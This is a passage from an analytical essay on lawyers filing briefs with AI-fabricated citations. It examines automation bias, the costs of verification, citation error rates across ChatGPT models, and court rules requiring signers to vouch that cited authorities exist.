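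A court in Hawaii sanctioned a lawyer over a brief written by a hired attorney from New York. The sanctioned lawyer told 404 Media that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree and that it is only a problem for those who get caught. Anyone who thinks this way is well aware of the risk and might respond to a higher chance of punishment.

### Why people stop checking a computer

A lawyer may know that AI makes mistakes and still not doubt the text on the screen. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report and followed its wrong recommendations when accurate instruments contradicted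 them. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

Training does not necessarily remove the bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

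The evidence from law is thinner. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues had law students complete six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research product called Vincent AI, or without AI. The students using o1-preview submitted some hallucinated material, while those using Vincent submitted about as much as students without AI. The trial does not show whether students passed on the model's fabrications out of trust, haste or something else.

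Restrepo and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a lawyer's trust may grow just before a language model invents a case. They built a highly simplified mathematical model of how a language model selects its next words. In their example, loosely based on *Mata*, the model produces six units of correct legal analysis and then switches to an invented case. A lawyer who spot-checks the opening paragraphs finds them accurate and may relax before reaching the fabrication. But the researchers assigned the numbers representing true and false content themselves, and they tested no lawyers. The example still illustrates the danger of checking only some citations.

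### Products made for lawyers

Lawyers have a better excuse for trusting a product from an established legal publisher than for trusting a chatbot. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed his client's drug trafficking sentence to the Sixth Circuit. The judges became suspicious because the file name of his main brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI product from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw.

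Howe admitted that a staff member had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel to create a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours, and prepared his reply brief in the same way. All the cases he cited were real, but three quotations were invented and he misrepresented two decisions. According to his brief, the appeals court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, but it had upheld one.

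Howe had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. His office had acquired CoCounsel only in August 2025, and he told the court he was "not familiar" with it. The six hours suggest that he was willing to work on the brief but did not think the quotations needed checking. Reading the two decisions would have revealed the errors, and perhaps he skipped that to save time. But his account fits misplaced trust better than it fits a calculated gamble.

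The judges rejected unfamiliarity as an excuse. They wrote that lawyers should not use technology, even from a trusted provider, without knowing how it can contribute to errors. They cited the study by Magesh and others that found errors in such products. They also faulted Howe for leaving staff to supervise the AI's work. They praised his candor but removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

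Other lawyers have made similar mistakes with similar products. Demir cites an October 2026 order in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a New York defamation suit by a video game journalist against a social media influencer (Bloomberg Law, *‘Gamergate’ Defamation Suit Survives Influencer’s Dismissal Bid*, 2025). The order concerned filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, the fabricated citations came from Descrybe.AI, which the judge's *Sanctions Order* describes as a legal research tool.

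Some lawyers misunderstood what their software did. *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, a blog post by the consultant Brinsa, describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose side cited non-existent authorities in eight court papers. She believed that her AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself, but it did neither. If that account is true, she thought her citations had already been checked.

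In *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, a New York case over a collapsed house, the misunderstanding involved a supervisor. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts that a junior lawyer did not check the AI's work and then falsely denied using AI. Her supervisor believed that the firm had recently bought a version of Westlaw with AI. The judge, Kevins (2026), notes in *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* that she ordered the sanctions hearing on her own initiative.

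Marketing may encourage this trust. Thomson Reuters' *Lessons learned from infamous ChatGPT lawyers* warns small firms against becoming "ChatGPT lawyers" and recommends "professional-grade AI", which it claims can save a lawyer up to 240 hours a year. It also mentions that courts increasingly require lawyers to verify AI-generated citations. Pfefferkorn argues that vendors should not let their marketing drown out their disclaimers.

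News of sanctions over ChatGPT could make the problem worse if lawyers conclude that they only need to switch to a different product. Ramirez switched products, though his courses on AI may also have taught him to check citations. A lawyer who only switches products has responded to the penalty but hasn't started checking citations, as judges want.

### Whether penalties can deter carelessness

The argument's first step is too strong. A penalty can work even when the lawyer sees no risk in a particular brief, if it has already led him to set up a routine. If an office files nothing until someone has opened every cited case, nobody has to suspect the AI's output to catch a fabricated citation. The lawyer has to weigh the risk only once, when he decides how his office will work, and by then he knows that assistants, colleagues and software all make mistakes.

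Several lawyers set up such routines after courts caught them. The Texas lawyer banned AI from his office and now requires staff to give him a printout of each cited case with the relevant passage marked. A Louisiana lawyer, who blamed her false citations on Westlaw's AI research tool, introduced manual checks in databases without AI. Both were trying to persuade a judge to be lenient, so their promises are weak evidence of what they did later. The promises also do not show that lawyers who merely read about a sanction change their routines.

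A court can also order the routine directly. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer who had filed unchecked citations to take a course on AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent such errors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). The judge imposed no fine.

Experiments on whether accountability reduces automation bias have had mixed results. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that participants made fewer errors if they were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in an earlier experiment with professional pilots (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked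 it more often and made fewer errors.

Lawyers are more like the pilots than like ordinary volunteers, since they are professionals using tools from their daily work. The threat of a fine is a form of external accountability, which made little difference to the pilots. But a sanction can end a lawyer's career, and no experimenter can threaten that. The studies therefore give some support to the idea that penalties can make lawyers more careful, but they don't settle the question.

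Routines also fail. The Boies Schiller associate assigned to check the citations missed one. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the firm had a policy on AI, and a partner ignored it. A routine that relies on another AI tool may fail for the same reason as the original draft, as Mostafavi found when he ran his briefs through several programs. Penalties can get more offices to adopt a routine without guaranteeing that it works.

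### Ignorance after three years of publicity

Ignorance was a plausible excuse in 2023 but is much less so now. Restrepo and colleagues point to professional guidance published since 2024, including the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 and guidance from authorities in Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina. All of it directs lawyers to understand an AI tool's limits before using it for clients. Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington, told NPR in April 2026 that she was surprised people were "still doing this when it's been in the news".

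Judges also warn lawyers in person. At a sanctions hearing reported in Law360's *Attys Urged To Challenge Clients Who Demand AI Research*, a federal judge in Connecticut urged lawyers to resist clients who want them to use generative AI for legal research, because it "aims to please" and can misstate the law. Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors* reports that a Connecticut judge found "subjective bad faith" by a lawyer who had filed two motions full of AI mistakes in a trademark dispute, although the lawyer was remorseful and had promised to change how he verified citations.

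Pfefferkorn draws the opposite conclusion from the publicity, that some lawyers never read warnings about the problem until their own cases make the news. She points to the dozens of new cases that followed the Bar Association's opinion of July 2024. She is probably right about some of these lawyers, but the cases alone do not prove it, because the same cases could have occurred if the lawyers had known the danger and not checked their citations.

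By 2026, it is hard to believe that a lawyer has never heard that chatbots invent cases. It is more plausible that he trusted a legal publisher's product or did not know his clerk had used AI, and general warnings about ChatGPT may not reach a lawyer in that position. The view that offenders never weigh the risk therefore explains part of the problem, most convincingly in cases like these. It does not fit lawyers who knew they had not checked their citations and filed anyway.

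For lawyers who have still not heard of the risk, a sanction works mainly by making it known. That could favour large penalties, which get more attention. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, Judge Hall said a big sanction might be necessary to send a clear message, according to Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'*, though she eventually imposed only $500. But a small penalty can become widely known too. The lawyer sanctioned $100 in Hawaii told 404 Media that news of it had "blown up" in the district after the Honolulu Civil Beat reported it, and that an opposing lawyer had brought it up in court. The lawyer said courts there had sanctioned others too, but nobody would find those cases without knowing what to search for.

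## The view that checking costs more than lawyers will pay

Some lawyers know that AI tools invent cases but file unchecked drafts anyway because checking would take too long. AI has made drafting faster, but lawyers read cited cases no faster than before, so checking every case uses up much of the time AI saved. In the earlier calculation, where checking a brief cost $900, it took a $15,000 fine to make checking worthwhile. If checking cost $90, a $1,500 fine, half the current median, would be enough at the same odds of punishment. On this view, courts have been raising fines when the real obstacle is the cost of checking.

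### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, gave the argument its name. Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, measures what an AI tool is worth to a lawyer by a subtraction:

net value = efficiency gain − cost of checking the output by hand

The paradox is that as lawyers trust AI with more of their work, they save more time, but a mistake also does more damage and the output needs a closer check. Yuvaraj concludes that the net value of AI will often be negligible in research, drafting and document review, though he calls this a hypothesis in a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). According to Law Journal Newsletters (2026), checking takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a great deal for core legal work.

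The legal news site Above the Law illustrates the argument with made-up numbers in *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*. A lawyer gives an AI tool a research task that would normally take ten hours, and gets an answer with 25 citations. Confirming that every case exists and supports the point could easily take eight hours, or about 19 minutes per citation. Checking everything would therefore reduce the time saved from nearly ten hours to two.

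*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), published in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj doesn't measure how long checking takes. It argues that lawyers have always had to check the work of juniors and experts, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. It also admits that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on, but reuse citations from old templates or read only the publisher's summary. A UK lawyer replied in the comments that he had never seen this in more than 30 years of practice. He added that a citation in a textbook leads to a real case, whereas someone looking for an invented one can search for a long time before giving up.

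Slaw is right that reading cases is not new work. The ten hours of ordinary research in the example would have included it. But old habits help to explain the sanctions. A lawyer who copied citations from a colleague's brief without reading the cases took a fairly safe shortcut, because the cases were nearly always real. The same shortcut with an AI draft is much riskier, and a lawyer who has never done a full check may resist starting now.

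If the paradox holds and checking cancels out most of the gain from AI, careful lawyers should have little reason to use it for research, yet surveys show its use growing quickly. Perhaps checking still leaves a worthwhile saving. Yuvaraj argues that lawyers underestimate how much work proper checking takes. Many may also keep the saving by skipping part of the check. The surveys cannot show which of these explanations is right.

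*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that lawyers do check AI-generated briefs because sanctions have made it more expensive not to. It cites the penalty in *Mata* and a federal court's order requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI as evidence. These show that courts have given lawyers more reason to check, but not how many lawyers started checking as a result.

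### What a full check involves

A real citation on the right subject can still be wrong. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. An AI tool answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule does set a 30-day deadline, but the next subparagraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A lawyer who looked up only the cited provision would find support for the AI tool's answer.

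Even experienced readers can disagree about whether a case supports a point. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), three legal analysts with litigation experience judged a mix of genuine citations and citations that Verma had altered, sometimes by changing only the page number. Their answers matched the expected ones for 88% of citations from court opinions and 84% of citations from briefs. Some mismatches may be due to a flaw in the test, since a different page of the same decision can also support the point.

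Reading every cited case doesn't reveal which precedents a draft left out. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that nothing in a draft indicates a missing precedent, so a lawyer can find one only by redoing the research. He also argues that lawyers cannot sensibly decide how much to check. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 allows less checking if earlier tests give a lawyer good reason to rely on a tool. But no one has established how often each tool fails at each legal task, so the lawyer must either check everything or accept a risk of unknown size.

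Williams cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material although the firm's written policy required independent verification. He blames the policy for not specifying how much verification was needed. The example is weak because some of the cases the lawyer cited did not exist, and a lawyer doesn't need an error rate to know that a brief should cite real cases.

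### Fewer invented cases, more citations to check

Better AI models could make checking less necessary. Liu and colleagues tested this with eight ChatGPT models, each of which had at some point been the default in the free version. They wrote their 92 prompts by working backwards from real filings that contained hallucinations. One prompt was a request for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff with little income pay the court's fees.

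The models produced more than 8,000 citations. Liu and colleagues looked them up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They did not count real cases cited for the wrong rule as false citations, so the full error rates would be higher.

The documents average about 11 citations each. If each citation has the same chance *r* of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a document contains at least one false citation is 1 − (1 − *r*)¹¹.

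| Model | False citations | Chance of at least one in 11 | Citations checked per false one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 96% | 4 |
| GPT-4o (mid-2024) | 1.23% | 13% | 81 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 53% | 15 |

The table shows that even at an error rate of 1.23%, a brief with 30 citations has a 31% chance of containing at least one false citation. False citations probably cluster in some documents, which would make the true chances lower than those in the table. Newer models also put more citations into each document, which cancels part of the improvement in the error rate.

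The newer models also cited less familiar cases. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times elsewhere, so a lawyer might well recognise them. For one version of GPT-4o, the median was 105 citations. Less famous cases may suit the argument better, but the lawyer is more likely to have to look them up.

Cheap drafting could also increase the number of documents. Liu and colleagues cite Cheng-chi Chang, who compares this to the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century argument that using coal more efficiently would increase the amount people burned. If lawyers file more briefs because each one costs less to write, the total work of checking can grow even as the error rate falls.

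The rise between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001), but it covers only one company's models. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) warns that measured rates of invented citations also depend on the database used for checking, because a real case missing from the database looks invented. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by checking citations against Westlaw as well as CourtListener.

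### Rarer errors and less watchful readers

Charlotin told NPR that the cases continue because "AI is just too good — but not perfect". A lawyer checking citations from GPT-3.5 would have found that about one in four was false, and would soon have learned to distrust the tool. At the error rate of the best GPT-4o version, the same lawyer could expect to check seven briefs of 11 citations each without finding a false one. If each citation takes ten minutes to check, finding one false citation takes 40 minutes with GPT-3.5 and 13.5 hours with that version of GPT-4o. The lawyer may stop checking because he has come to trust the drafts, or because he decides that checking is no longer worth the time.

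Lawyers would have to become quite a bit less careful to cancel out the improvement in the models. Suppose they left 3% of citations unchecked when a quarter of citations were false. If only 1.23% were false, they would have to leave 61% unchecked to file as many false ones. At GPT-5.1's rate, they would have to leave about 11% unchecked. It is easy to imagine the unchecked share rising from 3% to 11%, but much harder to imagine it reaching 61%.

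No source has tested Charlotin's explanation on lawyers, but it is plausible because Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found automation bias in people using a flight simulator. Researchers could test it directly by giving lawyers drafts with different error rates and counting the errors they miss.

### When no authority fits

Lawyers sometimes ask for a precedent that does not exist. Demir tested how AI models respond to a similar problem, using 5,314 multiple-choice questions from a collection called CaseHOLD. Each question gives a passage from a court opinion that cites a case, but leaves out the description of what that case decided. The model has to choose the missing description from five candidates. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right answer with a similar description of another case. He also added a sixth option to every question, which says that none of the others fits.

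When the right answer was missing, the six generative models still picked a wrong one, at rates from 38% of questions for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini, an older model. The rate was 67% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 81% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. In a pilot that also required GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence, it averaged 91% on its wrong picks, so a lawyer could not have identified those answers by their tone.

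These percentages are not error rates for briefs. Demir chose how often the right answer would be missing and picked replacements that resembled it. The models were mostly cheap ones, running at their lowest reasoning settings and without a search tool. A model drafting a brief can look for a different case or leave the point out. All the options described real decisions, so the test measures models' tendency to attach the wrong ruling to a case and provides little evidence about whether they invent cases.

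The result suggests that a model without a good answer will often supply the nearest substitute. That matters most for lawyers with weak arguments, such as Schwartz in *Mata*, who kept asking ChatGPT for decisions that supported his side. The substitute is likely to be on the right subject, so the lawyer has to do the slower check of reading the decision to discover the problem.

### Legal research products and newer models

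AI products made for lawyers are supposed to reduce the need for checking. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes marketing for Lexis+ AI that promises surveys of the law in all fifty states "in minutes" instead of weeks. The usual evidence against such promises is a 2025 study by Magesh and others, which found error rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates include every kind of wrong or unsupported answer, so the rate of invented cases was lower. The vendors have also changed their products since the study, so its figures are best read as describing earlier versions.

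More recent evidence about these products is mostly anecdotal. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis often cite cases that do not support the stated point. He gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might describe a split among the courts and cite a case that does not mention one.

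*AI Legal Research and Thoreau's Warning* (Dorf on Law, April 2026) describes a law professor's better experience. Claude cited the wrong authority for a legal claim and conceded the mistake when he objected. He put the same question to Westlaw's AI Deep Research, Gemini and ChatGPT, and all three led him to the right authority, which contradicted Claude's claim. One question is not enough to rank the tools. He knew which answer was right only because he had read the cases and checked whether later decisions had undermined them.

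The most recent test of the models themselves, *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), gave 33 models 500 questions based on Thai court decisions, with and without a tool for searching Thai statutes. Without the tool, only five of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, recalled any Thai law. With it, 27 of the 33 models did better and six did worse. Even with the tool, the best model scored only 7.78 out of 10 on the scale that Thai bar examiners use.

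Thai statutes are divided into numbered sections, which are probably easier to search than American case law, so a search tool may help American lawyers less. The scores also reflect legal reasoning, so they don't show how many invented cases a lawyer should expect. A lawyer using a current model with a search tool would still have to read the sources to check whether the model had described them correctly.

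### Who pays for the checking

A lawyer who charges $300 an hour and spends three hours checking a brief can bill the client $900 for it. A lawyer who works for a fixed fee, for a share of the winnings, or for free earns nothing extra for those hours. Joe Patrice, a senior editor at Above the Law, expects more lawyers to charge by the item, because AI shortens the tasks they now bill by the hour. NPR reported that this change could increase the time pressure on lawyers and tempt them to accept an AI tool's first draft.

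Hourly billing covers the cost of checking only if clients will pay for the time. Many clients expect AI to make legal work cheaper. The writer in Law Journal Newsletters says that every few weeks someone asks when AI will cut 20% from their legal bills. A client who expects a discount may object to paying for hours spent checking its output.

This is a reasonable account of lawyers' incentives, but no source compares error rates under different fee arrangements. Plaintiffs' lawyers, who often work for a share of the winnings, were responsible for more than half of the cases in Pfefferkorn's sample, but that proves little without figures on how many briefs they file. Some lawyers have told courts that they ran out of time, and Liu and colleagues cite three such cases, from New York, New Mexico and Kansas.

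Lawyers may also have to pay for access to the decisions. American court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service contains all of them. According to Liu and colleagues, the federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a single search. At $100 a search, looking up 25 citations would cost $2,500.

Free databases considerably reduce the cost of checking citations. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, or about 10%. A lawyer with 25 citations might have to pay for two or three searches. But free copies often lack the official page numbers, which makes it harder to confirm that a quotation is on the page cited.

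Database prices explain only some of the cases. Limited database access was one reason Schwartz turned to ChatGPT. But in six of Pfefferkorn's cases the lawyers had used Westlaw's own AI, so they were already paying for a database where they could have looked up the citations. Canadian lawyers have also filed invented cases, even though Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001. A tribunal in Ontario remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

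### Confirming that a case exists

The main reply to the cost argument is that the most embarrassing errors, citations to cases that don't exist, are also the cheapest to prevent. If looking up a citation takes two minutes, a lawyer can confirm that 25 cases exist in 50 minutes, which costs $250 at $300 an hour. If reading all 25 takes eight hours, that costs $2,400.

By the earlier calculation, the expected cost of not checking is $180 if the lawyer risks only the median fine, and $630 if courts also suspend one in ten of the lawyers they punish. At $630, the quick search is worth paying for but the full reading is not, so cost explains misrepresented authority better than it explains invented cases. In Charlotin's database, 58% of matters involve no misrepresented authority. The problem in those matters was presumably an invented case or quotation, and a quick search would have exposed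 the invented cases.

A lawyer writing a brief doesn't have to establish that a case does not exist. If he can't find it within a few minutes, he can delete the citation. The commenter on Slaw was right that establishing it can take a long time, but that work falls to opposing lawyers and judges, who have to search until they are confident enough to accuse someone of inventing a case. A lawyer who skips a two-minute search may therefore cause other people hours of work, which he doesn't pay for unless a court orders him to.

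Most lawyers seem to avoid filing fabricated citations. Vaquill counted 361 American entries involving lawyers for 2026. Even if there were 100 unrecorded filings for each, the total would be about 36,000, and Williams notes that New York State alone has more than 193,000 resident lawyers. Many of those lawyers never file anything in court, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most lawyers can manage a basic check. Some may only have been lucky. At GPT-4o's best rate, 87% of drafts with 11 citations would contain no false ones, so a lawyer could file one of those drafts unread and still have a clean record.

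## The view that rules and automatic checks would do more than punishment

A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists in about two minutes, but a fine comes only after he has skipped that check and someone has noticed. Some judges, bar officials and researchers want citations checked before a judge reads the brief. They have proposed making whoever signs a filing vouch for its citations, requiring a copy of every cited case, and having software look the cases up. A vouching rule still relies on punishment, since a court can enforce it only by penalising people who vouch falsely. Software could catch an invented case even if the lawyer ignored every warning.

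### Certifying the use of AI

In 2024 the Fifth Circuit considered a proposed Rule 32.3, which would have required lawyers and pro se litigants to certify either that they had not used generative AI to prepare a document or that a human had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. Elrod recounts in *Fletcher* that the court received 13 comments from judges, professors and practitioners. Many commenters called the rule unnecessary because lawyers already had a duty to give courts accurate information. A three-judge subcommittee recommended against the rule, and the court instead posted a reminder of the existing duty on its website. In Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, several law scholars agreed with the decision and hoped it would influence other courts.

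The Fifth Circuit concluded that existing rules were enough to deter misuse of AI, but two years later, in *Fletcher*, it said the problem was getting worse. That does not prove the rejected certification rule would have helped. The lawyer in *Fletcher* left AI out of her first explanation to the court. She later said she had used it only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs, but the judges did not believe her. She might have been just as willing to certify falsely that she had not used AI.

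Many trial judges have written their own requirements. Judge Nina Wang of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, who had fined Mike Lindell's lawyers in July 2025, issued one of the strictest that December. Her *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) requires every filing in her cases to state whether anyone used generative AI, and everyone who helped draft the filing must sign. If they used AI, they must certify that the citations refer to real cases and that a human reviewed the AI's text, even if someone later edited it.

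Other courts have chosen different rules. Yeary (2026), a lawyer who surveyed them for the Drug and Device Law blog, describes a local rule in northern Texas that requires lawyers to disclose AI use on a brief's first page, under its own heading. In western North Carolina, lawyers must certify that they did not use AI to prepare a brief. The Illinois Supreme Court has advised judges not to require disclosure, but the advice is not binding, and several Illinois judges still require disclosure. Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Chicago, withdrew his disclosure order because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome.

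Ontario's civil rules require whoever signs a factum (a written argument) to certify that they are satisfied that every authority listed in it is authentic, whether or not AI was used.

### Vouching for the citations

Several American courts moved in the same direction in 2026. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) explains that local courts had imposed differing disclosure and certification duties. The court replaced these with one statewide rule, under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". It also barred local courts from imposing their own AI disclosure rules. Within four days, the Eighteenth Judicial Circuit's *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026) rescinded the circuit's own order.

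| Court or body | Requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Signer represents that authorities exist and are accurately cited | In force since June 15 |
| Texas | Signer represents that he has verified the filing, and that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed in June; no final approval listed by September 22 |
| California State Bar | Duty of candor includes verifying that authorities exist and are accurate | Proposed; second comment period closed August 6 |
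| Tenth Circuit | Filer certifies that a human has verified all authorities and quotations | Adopted; applies from the start of 2027 |

The Texas proposal would replace the state's Rule 13. *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (Supreme Court of Texas, 2026) listed October 1 as the expected effective date, but the court had not listed a final version among its orders by September 22 (Supreme Court of Texas, 2026). In October, Demir still described both the Texas and California changes as proposals.

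New York and Connecticut have adopted rules specific to AI. New York's Part 161 requires lawyers and parties who use AI to understand its limitations and keep fictitious authorities out of their papers, according to the NY Daily Record (2026). Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's state judges went further, threatening to end the cases of people who do not independently verify AI output.

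The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, has similarly serious penalties. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the court may strike a document, dismiss the appeal, or treat the party as having given up the affected argument. It may also impose fines and some of the opponent's legal fees. Losing the argument removes any advantage the false citation might have brought, but the client bears that loss.

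### Whether these rules repeat existing ones

The most common objection to requiring a certificate is that a lawyer's signature already certifies the same things. In the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule*, which responded to AI fabrications, the presiding judge wrote separately about what a lawyer's signature already means. Ryan Walter makes the same argument about Rule 11 in National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026). A lawyer who recklessly files unverified citations is already breaking that rule, and Walter doubts that a second certificate would deter such a lawyer.

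The objection is strong against rules that only require lawyers to disclose their use of AI, but weaker against Florida's new rules and Texas's proposed ones, because both change what a court has to prove. In Florida, the signer vouches only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief" that a document has good grounds. The new promise about citations lacks that qualification, so a signer can break it by honest mistake, though the judge may still decide not to impose a penalty.

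Under the current Texas rule, a filing must be groundless and brought in bad faith or to harass someone before it can be sanctioned. Under the proposed version, any one of these would be enough, and what signers promise about citations would not depend on their belief. The change would therefore do in Texas much of what Rodriguez proposes for the federal courts, where some judges still require proof of bad faith. Texas would soften it by keeping a presumption of good faith and requiring judges to impose lesser sanctions first or explain why they would not work.

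California's proposal is harder to classify. The existing rule on candor already prohibits *knowingly* misquoting authority, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment making verification part of that duty. A lawyer who never checked could then be accused of failing in candor as well as competence. But a comment explains a rule without changing its words, so "knowingly" would remain.

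Joe Patrice of Above the Law argues that labels disclosing AI use will lose their meaning once AI is in all software. A lawyer who edits with Grammarly or finds a case through a web search may already not realise they have used AI. If a clerk secretly used it, the lawyer would certify in good faith that nobody had.

The legal research company Midpage raised a related concern with the California bar. It supports the duty to verify, but argues that singling out AI-generated authorities could imply a lesser duty to check the rest. Florida and Texas avoid both problems because the signer vouches for the citations, however they were produced. A California bill described by ComplexDiscovery would instead require lawyers to disclose generative AI use for every document they submit to a court.

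### Evidence that certificates work

None of these courts has published a comparison of false citations before and after its rule, so the evidence is indirect. Walter concludes from the growing number of cases that disclosure rules have failed. He counts more than 1,500 American cases in three years, but that is probably the worldwide total, because UNC Law Library found 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database that same week. Even an accurate national total would combine cases from courts with and without such rules.

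The federal court for eastern Texas offers a slightly better test. Its rule originally required only pro se litigants to verify AI-generated content. In October 2025 the court extended it to everyone, saying that it had seen more and more filings containing unverified AI output, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. The original rule clearly did not solve the problem, but the court did not say how many of these filings came from pro se litigants.

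Even a signature under penalty of perjury can fail to stop fabricated citations, as LoDuca's did in *Mata*. But a form that every filer must sign would reach lawyers who, like Ramirez, had missed the news about ChatGPT. A lawyer who signed it knowing he had not checked his citations would also be making a false statement in writing, which would make bad faith easier to prove. Both effects are plausible, and a certificate costs almost nothing, but no one has measured either.

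Henderson reports that Charlotin has found a worldwide decrease in cases this year. Charlotin's published list does not show a decrease for the year as a whole, since its 2026 decisions already outnumber those from all earlier years combined. The daily average did fall slightly after May, and he may have been referring to a recent decline like that. Charlotin attributes the decrease to greater awareness and better AI models. Neither explanation depends on certificates, though certificates may add to awareness.

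A proper test would compare similar courts with and without a rule, counting false citations per thousand filings. Florida's rule began on a single day across the state, which would help with a before-and-after comparison, but it replaced local certificates already in force in several places, so it changed less than an entirely new rule would have. A new rule may also make judges look harder for false citations, which would raise the number of cases they find.

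### Requiring a copy of every case

Walter proposes that lawyers file an "authentication folder" containing a copy of every case they cite. The court's electronic filing system would compare the brief's list of authorities with the folder and reject the brief if a case was missing. Judges who become suspicious already demand such copies, as Castel and Aycock did when they could not find cited cases. Walter would make that demand routine.

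Requiring copies of cited cases should work better than requiring a certificate when a lawyer is careless but honest. He would have to find each case to download it, so he would discover that an invented one does not exist before the other side or the judge spent time on it. A lawyer who had done his own research would already have most of the copies and would lose little time.

Walter thinks an invented case could never pass because it has no text to file, but the lawyers in *Mata* filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. A system that only matched case names against the filed copies would have accepted them. To catch them, a system would have to compare the copies with a trusted database, and it could then look up most of the citations there without any copies.

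A lighter rule could require a hyperlink from each citation to the decision in a public database such as CourtListener. The reader could then open the case immediately, and a broken link would be easy to notice. But about one citation in ten has no match in CourtListener. A sensible compromise would require a link where a free copy exists and an attached copy otherwise. A brief with 30 citations would then need about three attachments.

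### Free case law and training

Liu and colleagues argue that courts should publish all their opinions for free in an official format. They are mainly concerned about people without lawyers, who may be unable to check a case that is only on Westlaw or Lexis. Free access would help lawyers too, though it has not stopped Canadian lawyers from citing invented cases. Canada's free database, CanLII, does not let AI agents search it automatically, so free checking programs cannot use it.

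Liu and colleagues also want courts to warn people who represent themselves. They cite New Jersey's December 2024 guide for such litigants, which mentions neither AI nor the possible penalties for false citations. A warning there might help because many of its readers have never heard of the problem.

Judges often order offenders to take a course, and training could become compulsory for all lawyers. But the Fifth Circuit noted that the problem had grown despite numerous training sessions, news stories and articles. Training also did not stop the Pakistani doctors from following errors planted in ChatGPT's answers. Lawyers who learn in a course that AI invents cases may still not check their citations when they are busy.

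### How an automatic checker works

A program that checks citations has to do roughly what a careful law clerk does:

1. It finds each citation in the brief, together with any quotation and the legal claim that the citation supports.
2. It looks up the volume and page in a database, and compares the name of the case there with the name in the brief.
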